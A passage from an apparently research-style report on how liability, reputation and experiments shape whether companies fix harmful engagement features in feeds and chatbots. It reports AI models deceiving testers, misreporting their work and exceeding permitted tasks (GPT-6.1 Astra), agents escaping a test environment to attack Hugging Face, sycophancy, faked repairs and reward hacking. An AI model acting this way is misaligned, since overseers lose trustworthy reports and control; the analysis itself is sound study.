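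Expected liability is what the developer would have to pay in court, multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. Lost reputation is the profit the developer loses when customers, advertisers or staff hear of the harm and leave. Under this rule, the harm itself affects the decision only to the extent that somebody sues over it or the public learns of it.

### The price of one per cent of revenue

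Suppose a company takes in $100 billion a year, and a feature that some users can't stop using adds 1%, or $1 billion. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million to a young woman who had sued Meta and YouTube over such features. The company would have to lose about 167 cases of that size a year to cancel the gain.

Few injured people win a judgment. If the feature seriously harmed 10,000 people a year, and each injury were worth $6 million, the harm would total $60 billion, or 60 times the firm's gain. Keeping the feature would still pay unless more than 1.7% of those people sued and won.

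The example leaves out a good deal. Some of the omissions would make the company readier to fix the feature:

- Revenue is not profit. If the company keeps 40 cents of each extra dollar, 67 judgments are enough.
- The company also pays lawyers and settles cases, and a verdict can encourage more people to sue. Legal Reader's *Judge Refuses New Trial for Meta, Google Case* counts more than 3,300 addiction-related cases pending in California's state courts and another 2,400 in federal court there.
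- State governments can seek penalties far larger than one person's damages.
- The fix may cost nothing. Facebook's users were just as active after it stopped rewarding angry reactions.

Other omissions have the opposite effect. Courts are slow, and the Los Angeles plaintiff, who sued in 2023, still faces appeals. If the company can earn 8% a year on its money, a judgment paid after six years costs it only 63 cents on the dollar today, which raises the number of judgments from 167 to about 265. Departments within a company also have different incentives. The product team can show a gain within weeks, while the legal department deals with the lawsuits years later, perhaps after the team has moved on.

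### Why competitors may not expose the fault

A rival could in principle win customers by offering a safer product and telling everyone why it is safer. Economists have worked out several conditions under which this fails.

Michael Spence's *Consumer Misperceptions, Product Failure and Producer Liability* (1977) considers competing firms whose customers misjudge how likely a product is to fail. Firms supply the safety that customers will pay for, so customers who underestimate the risk get too little. Suppose a $6 part halves a 2% risk of a $1,000 loss, which makes it worth $10 to the customer. Customers who believe the risk is only 0.4% see a benefit of $2, so a firm that fits the part and raises its price by $6 loses sales.

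Spence's remedy is to make the firm liable. A firm that owes $1,000 for every failure saves $10 in payouts by fitting the $6 part, whatever its customers believe. But if only half of the victims claim, the firm saves $5 and leaves the part out.

Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson (2006), in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*, explain why a rival may gain nothing by educating customers. In their model, firms sell a basic product with an add-on, such as a printer and its ink. Some customers ignore the add-on's cost when choosing a product, while others foresee that cost and can avoid it with a little effort.

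Suppose a hotel room costs $100 to provide, and hotels charge $20 for extras that cost them nothing. Half the guests don't see the charge coming, and the other half spend $5 to avoid it. The hotel makes an average of $10 per guest from extras, so competition pushes the price of a room down to $90. An honest hotel that charges $100 with free extras could warn everyone about its rivals' charges. But a guest who listens to the warning pays $95 at a rival, $90 for the room and $5 to avoid the charge, and has no reason to choose the honest hotel.

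This depends on informed customers being able to avoid the hidden part easily. That is truer of a feed whose notifications users can switch off than of a flattering chatbot, because people who know that chatbots flatter may still mistake flattery for a fair verdict.

In the hotel example, competition hands the hidden revenue back to customers as cheap rooms. Paul Heidhues, Botond Kőszegi and Takeshi Murooka (2017), in *Inferior Products and Profitable Deception*, assume instead that the visible price can't fall below some floor. A free app is a natural example, because an app can hardly charge less than nothing. Firms then keep the hidden revenue as profit and have something to lose by exposing the practice. A firm with market share s stays silent if

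s × (f + a − c) ≥ v − c

Here f is the lowest possible visible price, a is the hidden charge, c is the cost of serving a customer, and v is what the product is worth to the customer. The left side is the firm's profit from silence, per customer in the whole market. The right side is the most it could earn by exposing the practice and winning every customer at an honest price. (The formula applies when f + a is more than v, so that informed customers would refuse the deceptive offer.)

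Suppose a free app brings in $10 of hidden revenue per user, costs $2 to run and is worth $5 to an informed user. A firm that exposes the practice can earn at most $3. Two equal firms each make $4 by staying silent, so neither exposes it. With four equal firms, each makes only $2 by staying silent, so a firm gains by exposing the practice and the deception ends. But if the app is worth only $1 to an informed user, no honest price covers the cost of running it. Deception is therefore safest in markets for the worst products, because no firm gains by exposing it, however many rivals it has.

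The model assumes that all customers understand a warning from any one firm, which makes exposing a harmful feature easier than it is in practice. It also assumes that products are identical, which makes exposing the feature less rewarding, because a firm with a better product has more to gain from the comparison. OpenAI did advertise reduced sycophancy as one of GPT-5's main advances, and users who missed GPT-4o then asked the company to bring it back.

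### The Pinto memo and the ignition switch

The best-known story of a company that put a price on its customers' lives is about the Ford Pinto, a small 1970s car whose fuel tank could catch fire in rear-end collisions. In the popular version, Ford calculated that an $11 improvement to each vehicle would cost $137 million in total, while deaths and injuries would cost $49.5 million, so it left the tank unchanged.

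Gary Schwartz, a law professor, corrected this account in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991). The memo was real, but Ford had prepared it for federal safety regulators who were considering a rule about fuel leaks in rollovers. It covered the whole industry's cars and light trucks, not the Pinto specifically. The figure of $200,000 per death came from the regulators and was an estimate of the loss to society, not of what Ford expected to pay in court. Schwartz also thought claims of hundreds of deaths were far too high, since the regulators had counted 27 in rear-end Pinto fires. He did not clear Ford, because there was evidence that its managers knew of cheap ways to protect the tank and held back partly to save money. The case supports the claim that cost influenced a dangerous design, but not the claim that Ford weighed the cost of lawsuits against people's lives.

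General Motors' faulty ignition switch is better documented, in an investigation the company commissioned from the lawyer Anton Valukas (2014) and in its 2015 agreement with federal prosecutors. The switch could slip out of position while the car was moving, which cut the engine and disabled the airbags. GM closed an engineering inquiry in 2005 without making a change, and the recorded reasons included the cost of the possible solutions and the time they would take. A better switch would have cost about a dollar a car, according to an internal document.

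General Motors began recalling about 2.6 million of the cars in 2014. Its compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths and paid about $595 million, and the company paid another $900 million to resolve the criminal case. Together these payments come to about $575 per recalled car, so a correct calculation in 2005 would have favoured spending the dollar.

Valukas found that engineers had treated the stalling as a matter of customer convenience and had not understood that the airbags would fail. A firm can only weigh the harms that its decision-makers know about. For the same reason, the threat of liability will do little to improve a chatbot if the people who approve updates see how often users return but never the complaints.

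### What courts have charged Meta

Half of the $6 million in the Los Angeles case was punitive damages, which punish the defendant instead of compensating the victim. The jury held Meta 70% responsible and YouTube 30%, according to the Los Angeles Times article *How the landmark verdict against Meta and YouTube could hit their businesses* (2026). If Meta pays in that proportion, its share would be about $4.2 million, equal to about 11 minutes of its 2025 revenue of $200.97 billion.

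The verdict matters more for its legal reasoning. Section 230, a 1996 US law, generally shields platforms from liability for what their users post, so the plaintiff's lawyers attacked design features such as autoplay and endless scrolling. Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused a new trial in June. According to Legal Reader, she wrote that substantial evidence supported the finding that Instagram's design caused harm independently of its content. Meta and YouTube have both appealed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) and ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). A reversal on Section 230 would weaken thousands of similar claims.

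No second Los Angeles jury has yet ruled on the argument. Two more teenagers were due to have their cases tried together in the autumn, but TikTok, YouTube, Meta and finally Snap settled with them. *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?* (Bansal, 2026) reports that the terms are confidential, so outsiders cannot include these payments when working out what a harmful feature costs a firm. *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (Novak Jones, 2026) reports that the next test trials start in March.

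Cases brought by states have cost far more:

| Case | Amount | Share of Meta's 2025 revenue | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles, one user | $6 million, shared with YouTube | 0.003% | Under appeal |
| New Mexico, child safety | $942 million | 0.5% | Meta has said it will appeal the jury's part |
| Multistate settlement, harm to teenagers | About $12 billion guaranteed over ten years | 0.6% a year | Approved by the court |
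| New Mexico, privacy and content moderation | $25 billion | 12% | Meta has said it will appeal |

The $942 million consists of a $375 million penalty that a jury imposed in March and $567 million that a judge added in August to reduce the harm, according to Mondaq's *Meta's $18 Billion Settlement* (2026). The jury found that Meta had misled consumers about the safety of its platforms and enabled the exploitation of children.

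The $25 billion penalty of October 2026 arose from the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consulting firm obtained Facebook users' data. A jury had found more than 43 million violations of consumer law. At $5,000 each, the penalty could have reached $219.5 billion, according to Common Dreams' *'Historic Day'*, but the judge reduced it to $25 billion. That would still cancel 25 years of the $1 billion annual gain in the example.

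New Mexico's lawyers asked for $35 billion to $40 billion, arguing that only a sum large enough to move Meta's share price would change its conduct. Boston 25 News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* reports that the shares were trading 2% higher after the $25 billion penalty was announced. Meta was due to publish its earnings that afternoon, so the rise may have been unrelated to the penalty. But an analyst quoted in Business Today's *Meta faces $25 billion penalty in New Mexico privacy case* (2026) thought the penalty was unlikely to affect the company's valuation much.

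This penalty was for misleading statements, so it is weak evidence of what compulsive design would cost a company. A company could avoid a similar penalty by promising less, without changing any features.

### The settlement that depends on rivals

Meta reached the multistate settlement in August 2026, during the second week of a trial in Oakland, and admitted no wrongdoing. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* puts the main agreement, with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, at up to $17.1 billion. A separate deal with Texas brings the total to about $18 billion. Calvert's *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (2026) reports that the four states at trial had been seeking roughly $200 billion in penalties.

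The guaranteed payments of about $1.2 billion a year are less than Meta would earn from a feature that added 1% to its revenue. Tax deductions would also reduce the cost. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that the states must classify at least half of the money as restitution. Companies can generally deduct restitution from taxable income, but not fines. At the federal tax rate of 21%, the deduction would save Meta about $1.3 billion in total.

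The required product changes may matter more, because they reduce use directly. Users under 18 get a default limit of two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram, and a block from midnight to 6am. The California Attorney General says only a parent can lift either restriction. Meta must also mute notifications during school hours and hide like counts. Teenagers can choose a chronological feed, but Mondaq notes that the engagement-ranked feed stays the default and that Meta doesn't have to remove infinite scrolling.

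An independent auditor with access to Meta's staff, systems and raw data will check compliance. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must draw up a plan to correct it, but the auditor's other recommendations are not binding. In *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026), Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit, says the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. Parents would then be unable to judge the data themselves, although JURIST says the public will get summaries. The auditing lasts five years, according to EPIC, a privacy organisation, while most of Meta's other obligations last ten.

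Meta told investors that it will pay about $5.3 billion of the money only if YouTube and TikTok introduce a one-hour daily limit, a night block and age checks, and each pays a matching sum. Meta's own limits also become stricter if its rivals accept similar terms, with one hour a day on each app and a block from 10pm to 7am. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler counts Snap among the rivals that must accept. If they don't, the daily limit and the night block expire after five years, according to News Anyway's *Meta Teen Social Media Settlement Brings Platform Overhaul and $17bn Penalty* (2026).

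In an open letter to YouTube and TikTok, Meta wrote that "we cannot do it alone". A teenager locked out of Instagram at midnight may open TikTok instead, in which case Meta loses the advertising revenue and the teenager still doesn't sleep.

A made-up example shows why each company might then wait for the other. Suppose a time limit costs an app $1 billion a year if its only rival adopts one too. If the app acts alone, another $3 billion of its revenue moves to the rival. An app without a limit faces $2 billion a year in expected liability. Its yearly gain or loss is then:

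| | Rival has no limit | Rival adopts a limit |
|---|---|---|
| App has no limit | −$2 billion | +$1 billion |
| App adopts a limit | −$4 billion | −$1 billion |

Each app is better off without a limit, whatever its rival does. Neither therefore adds one, and each loses $2 billion, although each would lose only $1 billion if both had limits. Expected liability would have to exceed $4 billion before either app added a limit alone. A rule requiring both to add limits at the same time would leave both better off.

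The settlement fits this pattern but doesn't measure what it costs Meta to act alone. Meta may have offered the extra $5.3 billion because it doubted it would ever have to pay, and it also gains if its rivals have to pay matching sums. Calvert reports a complaint that the deal is "regulatory capture via litigation", in which a company uses a settlement to shape the rules for its whole industry.

### The states' suits against OpenAI

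On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. They mainly claim that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful, particularly to children. Bernard and Hendrix report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) that the complaints also cite sycophancy and imitated emotion as evidence that the company manipulates users to increase engagement and build dependency.

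Florida sued OpenAI in June. Texas has sued too (FOX 7 Austin, *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors*). Oregon followed on 17 November with a claim for $2 billion (Konnath, 2026, *OpenAI Hit With $2B Suit From Ore. Over Kid Safety Concerns*). Oregon's complaint describes sycophantic replies as "calculated to tell users exactly what they want to hear" (quoted in Freedom Bunker, 2026, *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit That Cites Chilling Chats*).

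OpenAI responded to the October suits by citing its parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users, and said no system can be perfect, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

These are all allegations, and the one about intent will be hard to prove. OpenAI had goals for daily use, and employees say that the flattering update won its trial partly because it increased return visits. That shows that the company favored an update that happened to flatter, but not that it designed the flattery to hook people. The states may not need to prove intent, because a court could find that the sycophancy was an accident and still find the company's safety claims misleading.

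California's suit of 16 November is about the escape of OpenAI's agents from a test environment and their attack on another company, Hugging Face, but the remedy it seeks is relevant to any harmful feature. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the state wants OpenAI to give up the profits from the practices it is suing over. Such an order removes the gain instead of adding a penalty to weigh against it. It deters fully only if the company is sure to face it. If the chance of losing the profits is one in four, the company still keeps three-quarters of them on average.

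### Reputation, subscriptions and business customers

Companies often argue that they don't need lawsuits to keep them honest, because customers stop trusting a product that harms people and then stop paying for it. Evidence from older industries is mixed. Gregg Jarrell and Sam Peltzman (1985) found that recalls of drugs and cars cost shareholders much more than the direct expense of the recall, which suggests a large loss of goodwill. George Hoffer, Stephen Pruitt and Robert Reilly (1988) re-examined the car recalls and found little sign of such a loss.

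Meta's share price fell by more than 7% the day after the Los Angeles verdict. Even if the company was worth only $1 trillion, that is a loss of $70 billion, over 11,000 times the award. But investors were probably thinking of the thousands of other lawsuits, so the fall is better evidence of their fear of liability than of customers' disapproval. Meta's revenue grew by 22% in 2025, four years after newspapers published its internal research. It might have grown faster without the bad publicity, but users and advertisers had evidently not left in large numbers.

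Subscriptions weaken the incentive to keep people chatting longer. An app that sells advertisements earns more when people stay longer, whereas a flat-fee subscriber who chats for another hour only uses more computing power. But the developer still needs subscribers to renew, and people may renew because they are attached to a chatbot that is bad for them. Several companion apps that sell subscriptions make users feel guilty for saying goodbye.

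Suppliers have the strongest commercial reason to fix a harmful feature when their customers are businesses. A company that buys a coding agent loses money when the agent fakes a repair. Its engineers can check the work, and it can move to another supplier. A supplier with many such customers therefore has good reason to reduce false completions, even if its own log records them as successes.

But an AI system can harm people other than the business that buys it. The shop in the earlier example saves money on staff when its support bot makes customers give up, so a supplier may please the shop with a bot that serves customers badly. Those customers can shop elsewhere next time, if they realise that the shop still owes them a refund.

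## What has led companies to fix such failures

Companies that fixed failures their metrics counted as success mostly did so for one of two reasons. Some measured for longer or with better methods and found that the harm was reducing their own revenue or usage. Others acted after regulators, lawsuits or angry users made the feature too difficult to keep. OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to withhold a model called GPT-6.1 Astra was an exception, because the company found the fault by testing for it before any customer had the model.

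### Google's long experiments on advertisements

Google earns money when people click the ads beside its search results, so showing more ads brings in more revenue at first. But people who keep seeing poor ads learn to skip them, an effect Google's researchers call ads blindness. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how the researchers measured this slow change and what Google did about it.

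Running an ordinary A/B test for longer was not enough. Extra advertisements change the number of clicks immediately, and the size of that effect varies with the season and with other updates to the system. Those variations can easily hide a small change in people's habits. The researchers therefore compared the two groups while both were seeing the same pages:

1. For about three months, one group sees the normal advertisements and the other sees more.
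2. Both groups then see the normal ones.
3. Any remaining difference in how often they click comes from what they learned in the first three months.

This design gives no results until the trial ends. To get results earlier, the researchers also showed the extra advertisements to a new random set of users each day, for that day only. These users saw the same pages as those who had been seeing extra advertisements for weeks, but had not had time to form a habit. Comparing the two groups let the researchers measure the learning while the trial was still running.

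Across ten changes to the number or ranking of advertisements, people's willingness to click moved towards a new level along a roughly exponential curve. It rose or fell depending on the quality of the advertisements they had been seeing. Suppose that extra advertisements raise revenue by 5% at once, and that willingness to click then drifts down towards 8% below its old level. After t months,

revenue compared with before = 1.05 × (1 − 0.08 × (1 − e^(−t/2)))

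Revenue is still about 3% up after two weeks, but 1.5% down after three months and eventually 3.4% down. A team that tested for two weeks would add the advertisements. (The numbers are invented.)

In 2011 Google changed the auction that decides which ads appear, giving more weight to whether people were satisfied after clicking. It also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about 50% over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues report that the mobile cut improved people's experience and was good for the business. The long experiments therefore gave Google a commercial reason to do what its users preferred.

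The cut may not have been permanent. Search Engine Land's *Google Confirms Three Mobile Text Ads Showing On Some Queries* quotes a spokesperson saying that Google might expand the space for particularly relevant ads on a small portion of searches. The third ad often took up no extra screen space, so this is weak evidence of a reversal.

The effects at other companies vary. *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed* (Yan, Tiwana and colleagues, 2019) found that, in the first three months of experiments at LinkedIn, the long-term impact of advertisements was much smaller than the short-term impact. *Empirical Evaluation Of Cost Of Annoying Ads* found that people who saw intrusive advertisements on Yahoo's home page produced up to 6% less traffic, and that the reduction continued over sixty days.

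### Facebook's notifications and how often effects reverse

Notifications bring some people back to an app right away, so sending fewer usually looks like a loss. In a test lasting more than a year, Facebook sent one group of users only the notifications it judged relevant to them. Their time spent fell at first, but after a year it was higher than that of users who received the usual number. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) cites the result as one of the rare cases in which an effect changed direction. One possible explanation is that people who receive fewer notifications become more willing to open them.

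Meta (2022) reports that Instagram sent substantially fewer notifications, with no decline in engagement, after changing the model that selected them. The older model chose notifications that people were likely to click, even if they would have opened the app anyway. The newer one estimated how much difference each notification would make to whether someone opened the app.

Such reversals appear to be uncommon. Sigerson and colleagues base their paper on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most of the experts thought that short and long tests usually give the same result on whether a change helps or hurts, even if the size of the effect differs. At Netflix, for example, a decision made after two weeks would have matched one made after two months in 95% of 200 experiments.

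The remaining 5% can still matter because the largest platforms run 10,000 or more experiments a year. At Netflix's rate, two-week tests would give a different answer from longer ones in at least 500 of them. The experts also said that reversals were concentrated in a few areas, including changes to content quality and aggressive attempts to make money from game players. At Bing, for example, engineers deliberately showed some users worse results, and those users searched more to complete the same task but gradually came back less often. Kohavi and colleagues had expected this when they explained why Bing's accidental gain in revenue would not last.

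If reversals are rare, most harmful features that raise a metric in a short test will probably keep raising it, and a year-long holdout would confirm the gain. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025) recommends that platforms run holdouts of at least 12 months and publish the combined results. Publishing them would help even where the company's metric never falls, because outsiders could compare the gain with evidence of harm.

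### Quality scores and surveys in feeds

A platform can also change what it ranks by, without waiting a year for each experiment. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises the workshop of experts from seven large platforms that Milli and colleagues later cited. The experts discussed signals such as a score for a post's quality, a survey about a particular post, and a button for asking to see less of something.

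Platforms have a strong reason to keep some engagement ranking. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a mostly chronological feed in 2020, those users' time fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. The chronological feed also showed more posts from untrustworthy sources, because it removed some existing fixes, the quality scores that Facebook's usual ranking combined with predicted engagement.

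Quality scores can increase use in the long run. Facebook stopped using several of them, including those that demoted clickbait and pages stuffed with advertisements, for a random group of users. After a month, these users saw about 0.4% more posts than others and were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted tabloid videos, watch time was 0.5% lower after three weeks, but the company reported a later gain.

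The evidence for surveys is weaker. Five of the seven platforms already used predicted survey answers, as YouTube does, and several said at least one of their prediction models was associated with higher long-term retention. But Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence of this association. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions explained only about 4% of the variation in actual answers.

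On most platforms, only a few per cent of people use the buttons that let them adjust their own feed. The choice of default makes a much larger difference. According to an internal Meta document, 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to choose to, whereas 35% left them hidden when that was the default.

None of these signals gives a platform a usable measure of well-being. Changes to ranking usually move broad outcomes such as well-being or polarisation by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. A Facebook survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between users with the "meaningful social interactions" ranking and a group kept on the old version for six months. Companies can therefore find it difficult to steer by well-being even when they want to. (Several of the paper's authors work for platforms, and much of what participants said rests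 on experiments that nobody outside can check.)

### When the harm comes back to the firm

Google, Facebook and YouTube could discover their mistakes because the people who had a worse experience were the same people whose clicks and visits they were counting. Google's users, for example, learned to click less after seeing poor advertisements. The companies also had to run their experiments for long enough, and managers had to act on the long-run results even when the short-run results contradicted them.

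This condition fails when the harm falls on someone else, such as the friend who never gets an apology from a flattered user, or when it doesn't drive users away, as may be true of the "one more thing" farewell. Measuring long-run revenue or retention better then gives the company no reason to act.

### Replika's erotic role-play

Replika, a companion app made by Luka, sold romantic relationships with its chatbot as part of a paid subscription. Erotic role-play does not necessarily harm adults who want it, but in January 2023 the magazine Vice reported complaints from users whose chatbots had made unwanted sexual advances. The app also had no effective way to keep children out.

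On 2 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka to stop processing the data of users in Italy. It cited the risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people, and the absence of age checks. Within days, users around the world found that their AI companions refused erotic conversation. Eugenia Kuyda, Luka's chief executive, said the change was for safety. The timing suggests that the order contributed to the change, but does not prove it.

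Many users were distraught, and moderators of a Replika forum on Reddit posted links to suicide-prevention services. *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI*, a 2024 paper co-written by De Freitas, found that users felt their companion's identity had changed, and that this feeling was associated with mourning the old version and valuing the new one less.

On 24 March, Kuyda announced that people who had joined before 1 February could return to the 30 January version, but new users could not. This protected adults who had already formed a relationship, but joining early doesn't show that someone is an adult or wants sexual messages. In 2025 the Italian authority fined Luka €5 million, partly because it still found problems with the age checks.

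### Character.AI's chats with minors

Character.AI, whose users talk with fictional characters, took a much larger step after a longer period of pressure. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had talked with one of its characters for months. Other families also sued. The company at first responded with milder changes, including a separate model for teenagers, reminders about time spent and reports for parents.

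In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission demanded information from Character.AI and six other companies about the effects of companion chatbots on children. On 28 October, two senators introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors. The next day Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November, starting with a limit of two hours a day. It said it was responding to news reports and questions from regulators, including how such chats might affect teenagers even when its content filters worked perfectly.

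Fewer than 10% of users gave their age as under 18, and Karandeep Anand, the chief executive, told TechCrunch that he expected some of them to leave. The Wall Street Journal described teenagers saying tearful goodbyes to their characters. The company offered them other features, such as interactive stories. In January 2026, it agreed to settle with several families, including Garcia's.

Character.AI gave up a whole category of use. No company in this report has done that because of its own retention data. But Character.AI could do so while keeping more than 90% of its declared users. How complete the fix is depends on the age checks, since a teenager who passes as an adult can keep chatting. Adults can also still use the feature, and some may have the same problems.

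### The model that OpenAI withheld

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October in ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive in internal tests than its predecessor and sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done. It also went beyond its permitted tasks without asking for further instructions.

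OpenAI found the problem by testing whether GPT-6.1 Astra stayed within its authority and described its actions truthfully, which a count of completed tasks cannot show. Usage data might well have made the model look successful. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, it was better at avoiding "model laziness", in which an AI system stops before it has finished a task. An agent that continues past obstacles will tend to complete more tasks, including some that it should have stopped to ask about. If it then misreports its work, the user has less reason to complain.

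Withholding a model is also easier than changing one that people already use, because nobody has grown attached to it. But OpenAI was under outside pressure when it made the decision. Its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and the company had been disclosing further incidents. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* notes that Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight.

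A targeted test prevents a release only if managers act on the result. A month earlier, OpenAI had launched GPT-5.6 Sol despite a worse result on self-harm, citing online trials that showed no increase in bad replies. OpenAI has not published how often GPT-6.1 Astra deceived testers, so outsiders cannot tell how bad a result must be for the company to hold a model back.

OpenAI has yet to fix the fault itself. Engadget reports that the company will look for the cause, keep the same base model and use reinforcement learning to reward the right behaviour. Rewarding the right behaviour requires a way to check the model's account of its work, because training could otherwise reward accounts that merely sound truthful.

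### The cases compared

The table includes the better-documented cases from earlier chapters. Times run from the first known warning to the main fix, unless the table gives another starting point. "Unknown" means no figure or outcome is public.

| Case | Metric that rose | Who noticed | Trigger for the fix | Time taken | Cost on the metric | Complete? | Reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
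| Amazon pop-ups | Revenue | Staff | Long-run figures | Months after launch | Short-run revenue | Yes | Unknown |
| Google mobile ads | Revenue | Researchers | Long experiments | Two years of cuts | None in the long run | Partly | Perhaps slightly |
| Facebook notifications | Time spent | Analysts | Long experiment | Over a year of testing | Early loss, later gain | Unknown | Unknown |
| Facebook's weight on anger | Emoji reactions | Staff | Internal data | About three years | None found | Yes | Unknown |
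| Facebook's weight on comments | Daily users | Surveyed users, staff | Internal research | About two years to a first fix | Unknown | Only some subjects | Unknown |
| Facebook posts "bad for the world" | Sessions | Surveyed users | Internal experiment | Unknown | None after softening | Partly | Stronger version dropped |
| YouTube borderline videos | Watch time | Staff | Unknown | Over two years | Unknown | Partly | Unknown |
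| GPT-4o's April update | Approval, return visits | Some staff, vocal users | Public complaints | Four days after release began | Unknown | No, GG also flattered | No |
| GPT-4o's remaining flattery | Daily use | OpenAI's leaders, users | Replacement by GPT-5 | Over three months | Less appeal, according to Turley | Largely | Partly, for subscribers |
| Replika role-play | Probably subscriptions | Users, Italian regulator | Probably the regulator | Weeks | Unknown | No | Yes, for earlier users |
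| Character.AI and minors | Use by teenagers | Families | Lawsuits, regulators | 13 months from first suit | Chats by under 10% of users | Depends on age checks | Unknown |
| Meta's features for teenagers | Use by teenagers | Staff, press, states | Settlement | About five years from press reports | Unknown | Partly | Some limits may expire |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | None, unreleased | Testers | Internal tests | Before release | Lost launch | Model withheld | No |

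Only the fixes to Google's advertisements, Facebook's notifications and the weight on anger clearly had no long-term downside for the company. Facebook still took about three years to remove the weight on anger, so delay alone does not prove that a company was protecting a metric.

When a fix lowered a metric the company was still trying to raise, the company tended to weaken the fix, limit it to certain subjects or partly undo it. GPT-5 comes closest to an exception, since OpenAI reduced sycophancy before the wave of state lawsuits. But OpenAI then restored GPT-4o for paying users and tried to regain the appeal that had been lost. Character.AI accepted a clear loss under heavy outside pressure.

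The quickest fix removed the most obvious flattery and left much of the rest. Replika and OpenAI made the two clearest reversals after protests by people who had become attached to a chatbot, whereas nobody is known to have protested against receiving fewer notifications. Two cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that companion products will be harder to correct than advertisements, and that a company would do better to make such changes before people form attachments.

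The table cannot show how often companies fix these failures, because it includes only cases that somebody noticed and that left a public record. Suppose that companies have 100 such failures, that people notice 20 of them, and that companies fix 15 of those. A table of the noticed cases would show that companies fix 75%, when the true figure is 15%. The unnoticed failures probably also include more understated flattery and fewer conspicuous cases, such as praise for a soggy cereal café.

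The choice of what to publish also biases the evidence. Google and Facebook had good reason to publish experiments in which treating users better also helped the business. A company would have much less reason to publish an experiment in which a harmful feature kept raising revenue for two years. Sigerson and colleagues think that public accounts give reversals too much attention because they are interesting. But companies may also fix faults without telling outsiders, so the table may be missing some successes.

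## Whether the failures get harder to detect as models improve

If companies have 100 failures and people notice 20 of them, a better model could change either number. It may misbehave less often, or its misbehaviour may be harder to spot. What slips through depends on both:

unnoticed faults = all faults × share that reviewers miss

Suppose an old model gets 20% of its answers wrong and reviewers miss 30% of those errors, so 6% of all answers are undetected errors. A new model gets only 10% wrong, but reviewers miss 70% of those errors, so undetected errors rise to 7% of all answers. The developer would see recorded errors fall from 14% of answers to 3%.

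The worry that failures are getting harder to detect combines three claims: more capable models find more ways to raise a metric without doing better work, their results look more convincing to the people who judge them, and the harm becomes subtler or takes longer to appear. A new model could be worse in one respect and better in another, so each claim needs its own evidence.

### Finding more ways to raise the score

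Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as training pushes a model harder towards a proxy. In place of human raters they used a large reward model, whose scores they treated as the truth. They trained smaller reward models to imitate it, then trained versions of GPT-3 to score well with the smaller ones. The true score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy kept rising. Under reinforcement learning the true score followed

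R = d(α − β log d)

Here d is the distance that training has moved the model's answers from where they started (formally, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence). α is the early gain per unit of distance, and β is how quickly errors in the proxy eat into it. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the true score peaks at 1.36 when d is 2.7, falls to 0.98 by d = 5 and reaches zero at 7.4. A better proxy has a smaller β. At 0.4 the peak is 1.79 and comes later, at d = 4.5. (These values of α and β are invented.)

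Larger reward models had a smaller β in these experiments, but a larger model is not always harder to game. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open reward models, with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, on choosing between a good answer and one written to game the score. On average they chose the good answer in 68% to 84% of pairs, and the 20-billion-parameter model did worse than several smaller ones on most kinds of gaming.

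Gao and colleagues found little sign that more capable chatbots exploit a proxy more. They compared models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The true scores of both peaked at almost the same distance from the starting model, and the gap between proxy and true score was almost the same. They tested only these two sizes, and they warn that the pattern may break down once models can manipulate the proxy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same rise and fall in true score for methods that train on people's choices without a separate reward model. In that study, smaller models relied more on simple features such as length.

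Developers can delay the decline by collecting fresh feedback. If training covers the distance of 5 in four equal rounds, each with a new reward model and each as effective as the first, the formula gives a true score of 4.4 instead of 0.98. But the "true" score here reflects the raters' own judgement, so if they prefer flattery, fresh ratings will reward it too.

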